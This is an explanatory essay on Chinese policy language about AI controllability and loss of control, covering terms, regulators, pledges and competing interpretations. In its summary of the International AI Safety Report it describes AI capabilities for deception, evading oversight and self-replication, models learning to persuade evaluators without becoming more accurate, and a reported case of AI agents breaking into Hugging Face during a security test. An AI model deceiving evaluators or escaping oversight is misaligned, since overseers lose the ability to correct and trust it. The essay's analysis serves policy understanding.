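# How Chinese discourse on AI controllability evolved toward frontier safety commitments

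## The terms, the institutions and the Western idea of loss of control

Controllability is one of the oldest demands in Chinese AI policy. Since the late 2010s, officials, standards bodies and companies have called for "controllable" (可控, *kekong*) AI, a word already familiar from Chinese rules on computers and networks. Since 2023, a second term, "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*), has become increasingly common in Chinese discussion of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In its strongest sense, the term means AI escaping human control altogether. Seventeen Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments in December 2024, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke publicly of the risk of losing control of AI. Observers disagree about how much of this is new and what it obliges anyone to do.

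Part of the disagreement is about words. Chinese policy writers rely on a few terms that each have several English equivalents, and a translator's choice can make a censorship rule look like a rule against accidents.

### The Chinese terms

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so the Chinese phrase 人工智能安全 ("AI *anquan*") covers both AI safety and AI security. The Beijing organisation Concordia AI distinguishes the two for English readers in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), where AI safety concerns the harm that AI systems could do through accidents or misuse, and AI security concerns attacks on the systems themselves. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), English is one of the few languages that make this distinction.

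English translators still have to choose between "safety" and "security". In February 2024 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published requirements for generative AI services. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the title as "Basic Safety Requirements", while Concordia AI calls the same text a "security" standard. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, uses "safety/security" for a later draft. Most of the document deals with training data and with what a model may say, but a reader who sees only "safety" may expect tests for dangerous capabilities, and one who sees only "security" may expect a text about hacking. TC260's own English varies too. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from September 2024, has "safety" in the title and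 "safety and security risks" in a later heading.

The content rules point to a third sense of *anquan*, the political security of the state. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) examines the national standards that grew out of this work and took effect in November 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and guard against 31 risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values". One set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats Taiwan's democratisation as an example of "undermining national unity". Ten of the seventeen companies behind the December 2024 commitments contributed to the standards, and Colville concludes that *anquan* in the title of their pledge probably carries the same political meaning. The overlap shows that the companies knew the political sense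 well, but not that it was the only sense they intended.

*Kekong* ("controllable") has an even looser meaning. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing about Xi's July 2026 speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that the "control" in question may be political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Chinese writers also use the word for plain technical reliability, as when an engineer asks for a controllable robot. A banking regulator who asks for a "controllable" supply chain is instead worried about foreign vendors.

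Li Qiang, a scholar of military law (not the premier of the same name), found that the Chinese term *shikong*, "loss of control", has no settled meaning for AI. Li wrote the entry on the term in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. The first part of the glossary (2025) came out of a meeting in Munich that February, where CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposed twenty AI risk terms for exchange and swapped definitions of nine. Li defines *shikong* as either an AI system failing to run in line with the objectives people intended, or people being unable to effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition is broad enough to include a customer-service bot that invents a refund policy.

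Li also notes that the second edition of TC260's framework uses *shikong* to describe a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, because extremists could extract it from a model. The model may be doing exactly what its user asks. To define the concept more precisely, Li suggests borrowing two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it pays for or equips the group and also organises or plans its military actions. "Effective control" is narrower and requires proof that the state directly ordered the acts in question. Li argues that both tests can be applied by analogy, with the AI system in place of the armed group.

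Official texts also repeatedly distinguish "inherent" risks (内生), which come from flaws in the AI itself, from "derivative" risks (衍生), which come from its wider effects on society. Some translators, including Arcesati, write "secondary" instead of "derivative", which can wrongly suggest that these risks matter less.

### "Secure and controllable" before AI

The compound 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*) joins the first two terms and was in use long before anyone applied it to AI. By 2013 it had been in use for at least five years, according to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech*, a 2017 history of the phrase. The "guardian warriors" were eight American companies, including Cisco, IBM and Microsoft, whose products ran much of China's internet. Chinese commentators already distrusted these companies when, in June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance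 seemed to justify that distrust.

The phrase gained legal force in banking. On 3 September 2014 the banking regulator and three other government departments issued an opinion on "secure and controllable" technology, and detailed guidelines followed in December, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. Such technology was to make up 75 per cent of banks' IT by 2019, according to KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015). For certain products the rules required Chinese-owned intellectual property and government-certified encryption, and suppliers had to deposit their source code with the regulator. The United States objected at the World Trade Organization in March 2015. Beijing soon suspended the rules but kept using the phrase. Wang Yonghong, the central bank's technology chief, explicitly tied the term to local products in an article that an industry group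 summarised under the title *PBoC Official Advocates for Resuming "Secure & Controllable" Requirements in Financial Sector*. The US-China Business Council likewise treated it as an ambiguous label for domestic technology in *Technology Security and IT in China* (2016).

A 2018 national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018*, defined "secure and controllable" more carefully. A product qualifies if it protects three rights of its user against another organisation, the supplier. The supplier may not take the user's data without permission, operate the product remotely without permission, or exploit the user's dependence, for instance by forcing updates or maliciously cutting off supply.

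That standard took effect on 1 April 2019. Two months later China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) published a draft pledge on self-discipline for the AI industry, with an article under the same four characters. This time the danger was the AI system itself, and the article required that people be able to supervise it and promptly take it over to avoid harm from losing control of it. New America's *Translation* (2019) rendered the phrase as "secure/safe and controllable", which is clumsy but right. "Secure and controllable" would have sounded to an American reader like another procurement rule, and "safe and controllable" would have hidden the link to a decade of such rules.

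### Who issues what

The Communist Party leadership is at the top. Its main instruments are leaders' speeches, Politburo study sessions and the resolutions of Central Committee plenums, large meetings held once or twice a year that set the direction for the whole government. In July 2024 a plenum called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, regards this as one of the strongest public signs that the leadership is concerned. Ng also points to official study materials, with Xi among the editors, that class AI safety with biosecurity and natural disasters as a matter of public safety and national security.

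The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) turns such directions into rules. It dates from 2014, when it became the secretariat of a leading group on cybersecurity chaired by Xi. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC has led work on most of the country's binding AI rules so far.

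The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry and, with nine other institutions, issued measures on AI ethics reviews in April 2026, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China. The Ministry of Science and Technology's vice-minister spoke of keeping AI under human control at the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023.

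Much of the detailed writing on frontier risk happens a level down, in three bodies whose names look alike and whose powers do not:

- TC260 writes standards. Formally it belongs to the national standards body, but the CAC guides its work. In 2026 it set up a dedicated working group on AI safety, as AI Safety in China reported.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry. It has tested AI products for outside companies since 2018. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps to sell a product. CAICT opened a new round of tests in 2026, which the newsletter ChinAI covered in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.
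- The AIIA, which CAICT manages, is an industry alliance dating from 2017. By 2019 it had more than 250 regular members, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were among its vice-chairs. New America called it "pseudo-official", which is fair: four central government departments oversee it.

With so many bodies involved, it is hard to say who would decide that a particular model is too dangerous to release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) lists eight ministries, agencies and security organs with a stake in the question, plus newer technical networks, and finds that none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risk. It finds a parallel problem in the United States.

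### Which documents bind

A sentence about human control means one thing in a regulation and another in a pledge. From strongest to weakest, the kinds of document are these:

| Kind | Usual issuer | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Binding, but often vague until regulators fill in the detail | Cybersecurity Law (2016) |
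| Regulation | CAC, alone or with ministries | Binding on the services it covers | Rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI |
| Standard | TC260 and other standards committees | Often voluntary on paper | Requirements for generative AI services |
| Guidance | TC260, CAICT | Not binding | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Voluntary pledge | AIIA, companies | The signatories' word | Company commitments of December 2024 |

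Party resolutions and speeches do not fit on this scale because they set no specific rules for developers, yet they direct the work of every institution in the table.

The top row contains little on AI. The government announced plans for an AI law in June 2023, and two groups of scholars soon published drafts. According to AI Safety in China, the official legislative plans for 2025 did not give the law priority, though it stayed on the agenda. Xi was still calling for new AI laws in July 2026.

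Lower-level documents can have more force than their labels suggest. Before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a company must register it with the authorities and carry out its own safety assessment. According to Ng, these self-assessments largely follow TC260's requirements of February 2024. In practice, a technical document with no legal force of its own thus became one of the conditions for entering the market. At least 117 generative AI products had registered by March 2024. Ng thinks regulators could use the same process for frontier risks, for example by adding a test of whether a model can help to make biological weapons.

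Guidance can also become binding over time. Sheehan and Singer compare TC260's framework with the voluntary risk framework of the American standards institute NIST, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards and rules much faster. TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out its first framework within four months, and ten days after the second edition it was looking for organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. But their example of standards that had already become binding by October 2025 is the labelling of AI-generated content, and they describe control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules. These early cases show that guidance can become binding, but they are weak evidence of whether guidance on loss of control will do so as quickly.

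### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the Western concept of loss of control. "Western" is a loose label. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, and most of the writers work in Europe or North America. But China has a representative on the report's expert panel, and two Tsinghua scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers.

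The report defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It classes a model that helps a terrorist as malicious use, because somebody still controls the model. It classes a model that makes things up or botches a task as a reliability problem, because people can correct it or switch it off. *Shikong* can cover all of these.

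Three things would have to come together. The first is capability, and the report lists seven abilities that matter, without claiming that the list is complete:

- acting autonomously, which includes making plans and carrying them out despite obstacles;
- deception, meaning behaviour that systematically gives others false beliefs;
- "theory of mind", the ability to infer what people believe and want;
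- situational awareness, such as recognising that a test is under way;
- evading or disabling oversight;
- persuasion;
- replicating and adapting without help, by making and maintaining copies or variants of itself.

Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough, or at what level. The definitions refer only to a system's observable behavior, so they apply whether or not an AI is conscious.

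Capability alone does no harm, so the second condition is a propensity to use it against human control. Someone might build or instruct a system to do that, but the more common worry is misalignment, where a system's goals conflict with what its developers or users intended. Training can produce misalignment in at least two ways. First, if people reward a goal that is a poor substitute for the one they want, the system learns the substitute. In one experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. Second, the system can generalize wrongly from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

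The third condition is opportunity, which depends on how critical the deployment setting is, what the system can access, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing might be able to copy itself to other machines, whereas a customer-service chatbot has no such opportunity. Experts who accept this framework still disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time.

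All of this concerns what the report calls *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. A footnote excludes the *passive* kind, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily, for decisions and other important social functions, that human control erodes. This can happen without any system deceiving anyone, and even if every off switch still works. The 2019 demand that people be able to take over a running system is a sensible precaution against active loss of control, but it offers much less protection when people still have the means to take over but have lost the skill or no longer see a reason to.

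## Four readings of China's talk of AI control

People who follow Chinese AI policy disagree about what the talk of control means, even though they read the same speeches, frameworks and pledges. Some think China has come to share the worry that AI could escape its overseers. Others think the Party mainly wants to control information. A third view is that the words serve diplomacy and trade and change little. Beijing itself says that AI is governable and that foreign calls to slow down are a way of holding China back. Few of the people discussed below hold one of these views in pure form, and several offer arguments for two of them.

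### Convergence

In 2024 Concordia AI described a growing convergence of views among the major powers. Its evidence was mostly diplomatic. China had signed the Bletchley summit declaration, issued a joint statement on AI governance with France and pursued talks with the United States. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a worldwide "pacing" of frontier development, and Beijing rebuffed the idea. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI nevertheless saw "more common ground than people might assume", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Framework 3.0, which had just come out, covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement, the hypothetical point at which AI can upgrade itself. In Wagner's argument, a government can refuse to slow down and still believe much of what Amodei says about the danger.

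Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading developers in the two countries when he examined the Chinese company pledge of December 2024. China Media Project quotes that phrase and disputes it. Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan argues that Chinese policy documents never defined AI *anquan* precisely and have begun to use the term to cover international worries about existential risk. If so, what the term covers could change a great deal before anyone needed a new one.

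Some Chinese scholars make the same claim more strongly. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, called Framework 2.0 a "major leap" in the logic of governance because its core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained the new principle as a guard against runaway risks to human survival. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, so the regulator was at least willing to let this reading circulate. But Wang also lists national security and social stability, alongside human survival, among the things the framework protects.

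In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that Chinese officials would change their minds because Chinese models have improved. In Lu's account, while those models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, decision-makers face that problem too.

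The Carnegie researchers are cautious about the convergence reading. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found that safety concerns had risen on Beijing's list but were still bound up with geopolitical competition and technological progress. In an interview for Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, Sheehan added that Americans fit every incident into a story about approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do what human experts do across many fields), while China's leaders have not started from that conclusion. Two months later *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative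 an outlet, and cautions that some may read it as the journal's view rather than a shift in policy. The convergence reading is therefore defensible as a claim that concern has risen, though that concern may still rank well below others.

### The Party's control

Channing Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that studies technological competition. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), Lee accepts that China has a debate about AI but argues that outsiders mistake its subject. In Lee's account, Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast models should improve compared with people's ability to test and secure them. The dominant Chinese tension is between control and speed. Officials worry first about whether the spread of AI weakens the Communist Party's command over information, data and social order, and by "speed"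 they mean the pace of adoption as much as the pace of invention.

Lee maps this tension onto the bureaucracy, with the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control, and the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, on the side of speed. The latter two are central to a programme meant to take adoption of AI agents and new smart devices past 90 per cent by 2030. Scientists and officials who worry about frontier risk seem to have far less authority than either camp. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk that began with political security and included stronger Party leadership among its remedies. Lee asks whose control is meant by the Chinese demand for "human control".

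Company incentives have the same effect. A developer can lose business this year if its chatbot gives the wrong answer about a politically sensitive subject, while a model that crosses some threshold of dangerous capability is a problem for later. So a Chinese manager who sincerely worries about catastrophe still has good reason to spend the next hour of staff time on censorship.

Alex Colville of China Media Project calls the convergence "imagined". Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur cultural preservation. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's named some and added similar praise. By the standards behind China's content rules, the evasive answers are the safe ones. Colville also uses the idea of catastrophic risk to argue against convergence. At least one Western writer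 on the subject, Benjamin Hilton, counts AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion among the possible catastrophes. If Hilton is right, a model that obeys its overseers perfectly could itself be a catastrophic risk.

Other writers make only parts of this case. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) says Beijing's more immediate nightmare is people using AI to tear society apart. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet of the public debate to "control, not consent", so silence should not be taken for agreement with the official line.

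Rebecca Arcesati's version is more cautious. Writing in DigiChina's forum about Xi's July 2026 speech, Arcesati finds it "not immediately clear" that China's leaders are concerned about alignment as the international safety community understands it. Xi's mention of "inherent" risks may be a sign that they are. Any limits on access to Chinese open models, which reports say are possible, could reflect the same concern or a wish to stop know-how from leaking abroad.

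Arcesati also raises the possibility that control means more than preventing rogue AI or censoring content. An essay in *Qiushi*, published the day before the speech, suggested that human control includes keeping human judgment and power. The essay appears to be Wen Ping's (2026) *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a human tool"). Wen asks whether people will give up their own judgment and defer to an algorithm's output, but sees a deeper danger in AI deciding who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge it. This is close to what the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control. Wen wants the public to be able to understand algorithms, but doesn't discuss whether they may question the officials who set the algorithms' rules.

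Neither Lee nor Colville claims that China's talk of AI control is only about political control. Lee says that loss-of-control risks are "not absent" from Chinese policy, that companies' safety work is real, and that the two bureaucratic camps overlap, since the CAC also oversees TC260's safety frameworks. Colville thinks scientists and policymakers on both sides are right to talk about catastrophic risk.

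### Words ahead of action

Some of the best sceptical arguments come from people who also see convergence. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called the founding of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, a "pivotal moment" for frontier AI governance in China in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They then asked whether the new body was mostly talk in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers.

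They had reason to ask, because in 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It mainly represented China abroad and could not yet do much independent research or testing, although many observers had expected the Party's 2024 call for an AI safety oversight system to produce an institute that tested models at home. None of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Singer and colleagues conclude that frontier safety comes second to development and growth in Chinese policy, both at home and abroad.

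CnAISDA's form as a coalition of existing institutions is weak evidence about China's sincerity, since its Canadian and French counterparts are also coalitions. The missing budget is stronger evidence, because a government that wanted only a platform for diplomacy would have little need to fund a laboratory.

The sceptical reading also requires China to have a motive, and there are at least two. Lu points out that, as Chinese models catch up, China's leaders gain more from showing foreign audiences that they share those audiences' concerns, especially in markets where adoption could affect the global competition. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also in DigiChina's forum, describes a rare commercial opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI while the US lacks cheap, open alternatives. Lu leaves open whether the new attention to safety is "strategic or opportunistic".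 Schaefer expects it to have consequences either way, most likely more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese providers may release.

A Chinese lab can take loss of control seriously and still do very little about it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. They believe that American labs are dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and that they can build on the results. Relying on American labs is risky, because they might not solve these problems or might not publish the solutions.

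### Beijing's own case

Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The official argument is that governing AI and developing it are the same project. The Qiushi Online commentary *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* ("Let the fine steed of AI run both fast and steady", 2026) says that AI development stagnates without speed and becomes a gamble without stability. It also argues that regulation helps a country develop AI faster, because clear and stable rules show companies where the limits are, which makes innovation less uncertain and gives people more confidence to invest in AI and use it.

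In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable system for developing AI"), published in the *People's Daily* on 1 December 2026, Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, says developers should build safety into their software frameworks, computing infrastructure and products rather than add it afterwards. Zhang calls for close monitoring, audit trails and a human backstop for high-risk systems, and lighter rules for low-risk ones.

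All of this is consistent with Beijing accepting that people could lose control of AI. In July 2026, after AI agents from the American company OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test, Zhong Yan (2026) discussed this risk on *Qiushi*'s website in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI loses control?"). Zhong cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of complete loss of control, gives the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, and says that more and more people consider the risk real. Zhong's answer is to govern AI faster while developing it, and certainly not to refuse to develop or use it. Zhong faults Europe for regulation that hampers innovation and the United States for leaving too much to the market, citing OpenAI's runaway agents as proof.

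That view leads easily to suspicion of American calls for restraint. Alongside his proposal, Amodei said he wanted to keep the democracies' lead in AI "as large as possible" and supported export controls on advanced chips. To Beijing, that looked like containment. Lim (2026) reports in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Lim thinks Beijing wants an equal role where countries set the standards.

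The case is weakest where it assumes that China could shut down a rogue AI. Lily Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), an account of the mood in Beijing, describes how simple the response could be: pull the plug, black out the internet and round up those responsible. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia thinks that central authority over infrastructure might help China respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could. But Leia Wang of Carnegie doubts that either government is ready for a loss-of-control incident, according to The News International. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, and a blackout in China would not stop copies running abroad.

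Not all prominent Chinese voices reject a slower pace. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one of CnAISDA's leaders, argued in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator that safety should be the top priority in building superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts under the words "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

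### Where the readings part

Much of what these readings claim can be true at once. Officials can fear both a rogue model and an unruly public, and Wang Yingchun's list of what the framework protects can cover both. They can also believe in a risk and underfund the work on it. Wagner accepts that Beijing rejects a slowdown but still finds common ground on the danger. The stronger versions of the readings do conflict. Control cannot be chiefly about both Party command and human survival, and if the language changes little, Beijing's claim to be governing AI as it develops has little substance.

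Climate policy suggests one way to test sincerity. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that China's leaders genuinely believe in climate change because they have done things that energy security alone would not justify, such as trying to move away from coal, which China has in abundance. The equivalent for AI would be a sacrifice that censorship, commerce and diplomacy cannot explain. Withholding a popular model's weights because the model could help someone make a pathogen would count, but filtering questions about Taiwan would not, since censorship explains it.

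The disagreement comes down to five points:

1. What must people control? For Wagner and Hong it is an AI system that might act against them, for Lee mostly the flow of information, and for Wen people's own dependence on machines. Official vocabulary does not settle the matter. Arcesati takes the word "inherent" as a possible sign of worry about flawed models, but Zhang puts the public-safety harms of systems going out of control under "derivative" risks.

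2. Who must control it? "Human control" could mean the engineers who run a system, the company that owns it, the public or the Party. Zhang gives companies the main responsibility for safety and the state the job of supervising them. Lee's objection is that every Chinese institution ultimately answers to the same Party centre.

3. Do the texts oblige anyone? Lu finds only modest requirements on the underlying models so far, with most of the emphasis on applications. Schaefer expects that to change, and Beijing's own writers call for more law. For a sceptic, a framework that no developer has to follow is still just words.

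4. Do companies act? Singer takes their promises as evidence of agreement and also reports that signatories have not kept them. Secrecy makes this hard to judge. According to SCSP, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, and from the outside that is difficult to tell apart from doing nothing.

5. Can shared wording carry an agreement? Colville's argument implies that two governments could sign the same sentence about "AI safety" and mean different things by it. Lee notes, however, that in September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, although neither agreed to slow down. Chan thinks AI safety has to become a domestic priority for Chinese policymakers and cannot look like a foreign demand. Zhang wants governments to cooperate on testing and emergency response, provided that China protects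 its national security and development interests.

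## What "controllable" meant in the principles of 2019 to 2021

Chinese institutions were calling for controllable AI years before foreign governments began holding summits on AI safety, so those summits cannot have prompted their earliest texts. Between 2017 and 2021 they produced a national plan, three sets of principles and a code of ethics, all of which use the word "controllable". The drafters seem to have been thinking mostly about cars, robots and consumer apps, though one group was already considering superintelligence.

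### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) uses the word "controllable" three times. The first use is a call for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", just after a list of worries about jobs, privacy, legal theory and international norms. The second is a call for "secure and controllable" applications, in a sentence that also calls for China to occupy the "technological commanding heights". The third is in a passage on supervision, where the planners wanted regulators to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

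These passages are about controlling the course of a technology through Chinese society, a task that falls mostly to the state. None of them is about a person trying to stop a machine. The planners also wanted to use AI itself as a means of control. They called for intelligent monitoring, warning and control systems for public security, and they expected AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" in time to help maintain social stability. The passages offer good evidence for the view that Chinese talk of control is mainly about political order.

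The plan addresses human control of running machines in its research agenda, which lists work on systems with a "human in the loop", driving shared between person and computer, and AI support for safety at nuclear power plants. Under the plan, safety laws would start with autonomous driving and service robots, and China should have "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025.

The plan's closest reference to runaway AI is "robot alienation", which the planners wanted to study with other countries but did not define. In Marxist writing, alienation can mean that something people have made comes to dominate them, so the phrase may mean more than faulty robots, though it is only two words in a very long plan. Elsewhere the planners set researchers the goal of hybrid human-machine intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", with no safeguard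 attached.

Xi Jinping took up the vocabulary at a Politburo study session in October 2018, when he asked officials to watch for the potential risks of AI and to ensure its "security, reliability, and controllability", in the wording of CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021). After that, anyone drafting AI principles in China had good reason to mention controllability.

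### Three documents in four weeks

Three groups did so in May and June 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the science ministry and the city government, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May. The AIIA published its draft pledge on 31 May. On 17 June, an expert committee set up under the 2017 plan issued *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*.

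| | Beijing AI Principles | AIIA draft pledge | National governance principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was behind it | Research institutes, universities and an industry league | Industry alliance managed by CAICT | National expert committee |
| Status | Published initiative | Draft, open for comment until 30 June | Published principles without penalties |
| Power over a running system | Ways to revoke data and services when something unexpected happens | Supervision and prompt human takeover | Auditing and monitoring |
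| More advanced AI | Research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | Research on potential risks in general | Research and foresight on "higher level" AI |

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* list "controllability" under "Control Risks", a principle for developers, alongside maturity, robustness and reliability. These are ordinary engineering goals, meant to protect the data, the system itself and its surroundings. Superintelligence comes up much later, in the section on governance, where a principle called "Long-term Planning" encourages continuous research on its risks and "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. The document does not specify what those designs might be, or whether a superintelligent system would be controllable in the earlier sense. It also calls for countries and organisations to cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race".

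Still, some of China's leading AI researchers had publicly endorsed a concern about superintelligence by May 2019. The principles' lead drafter, Zeng Yi, was still arguing seven years later that safety should come first in building superintelligence. Peking and Tsinghua universities endorsed the principles, as did the industry league. According to *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), from the state news agency Xinhua, the league involved Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The article covered privacy and employment but didn't mention superintelligence.

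The AIIA's draft went furthest on control. Most of its Article 5 calls for reliable operation, risk assessment and protection against tampering, and the last sentence calls for human takeover to avoid the effects of "loss of system control". Here, loss of control means that a particular system has stopped doing what its operators want. Other articles in New America's translation are consistent with this meaning. Article 8 calls on companies to identify quickly who is responsible for a harm and to develop new kinds of insurance, which are sensible measures for accidents but would not help with an irreversible catastrophe. Article 11 would have signatories make controllability measurable and build the capacity to assess it. Only Article 1 raises a broader concern, that AI might end up "weakening and replacing humanity's position", and it includes no mechanism for preventing this.

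It is unclear whether the AIIA ever finalised the pledge. When the draft came out, New America could not tell whether all the alliance's members would sign a final version. Two years later, the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), counted the pledge among China's three seminal texts on AI ethics and treated it as an industry commitment to self-regulation. That suggests the alliance did not simply drop it, but MERICS described a consultation and named no final text or signatories. The takeover requirement should therefore be cited as a proposal, though it had some official weight. CSET, the Georgetown University centre, explains that the Chinese state uses such alliances to bring companies, universities and local governments into line with its priorities.

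MERICS calls the national committee's principles the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics at the time. They contain no takeover clause. Under the heading 安全可控, the committee asked developers to keep improving transparency, reliability and controllability. In the Chinese text, systems are to become auditable, open to supervision, traceable and trustworthy "gradually" (逐步), a qualification missing from the English version that China Daily published. Developers could meet all of these requirements by keeping good logs for an inspector to review afterward.

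The same principle also uses two Chinese terms whose difference is lost in English. The word for a controllable system is 可控, which describes a property of the machine. When the committee asked for "control capacities", it used 管控, which suggests management and regulation by an institution, but the committee did not say which one.

It is hard to know why the committee left out takeover. It finished seventeen days after the AIIA published its draft, and its eight short principles cover topics from privacy to green development, which leaves little room for operating procedures. The committee surely knew of the longer-term worries, since Zeng Yi was a member, and in its last principle it called for continuous research on the risks of more advanced AI. But the strongest language on human control in 2019 came from an industry draft rather than the state's own text.

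Companies also had principles. In 2018, Tencent called for AI that was "available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable". MERICS found that few firms had turned such promises into procedures. The facial recognition company Megvii set up an ethics committee, but one of its listed international members said he had never joined.

### "Always under human control"

On 25 September 2021 the national committee issued a longer code, the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. Its fourth basic norm, on making AI controllable and trustworthy, gives people full power to make their own decisions. They may refuse AI services, and they may leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. The norm also requires that AI always remain under human control.

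The translations differ on two important points. CSET's version, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), gives people the right to "terminate" a system's operation, while another, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has "suspend". The Chinese text uses 中止, which in legal drafting usually means a pause, rather than 终止, which means ending something for good, so "suspend" is the likelier reading. The second translation also includes the phrase "meaningful human control", which is familiar from international debates about autonomous weapons. The Chinese text has no word for "meaningful", so someone who read only that translation might think the committee had adopted a foreign concept, when its wording was plainer and more absolute.

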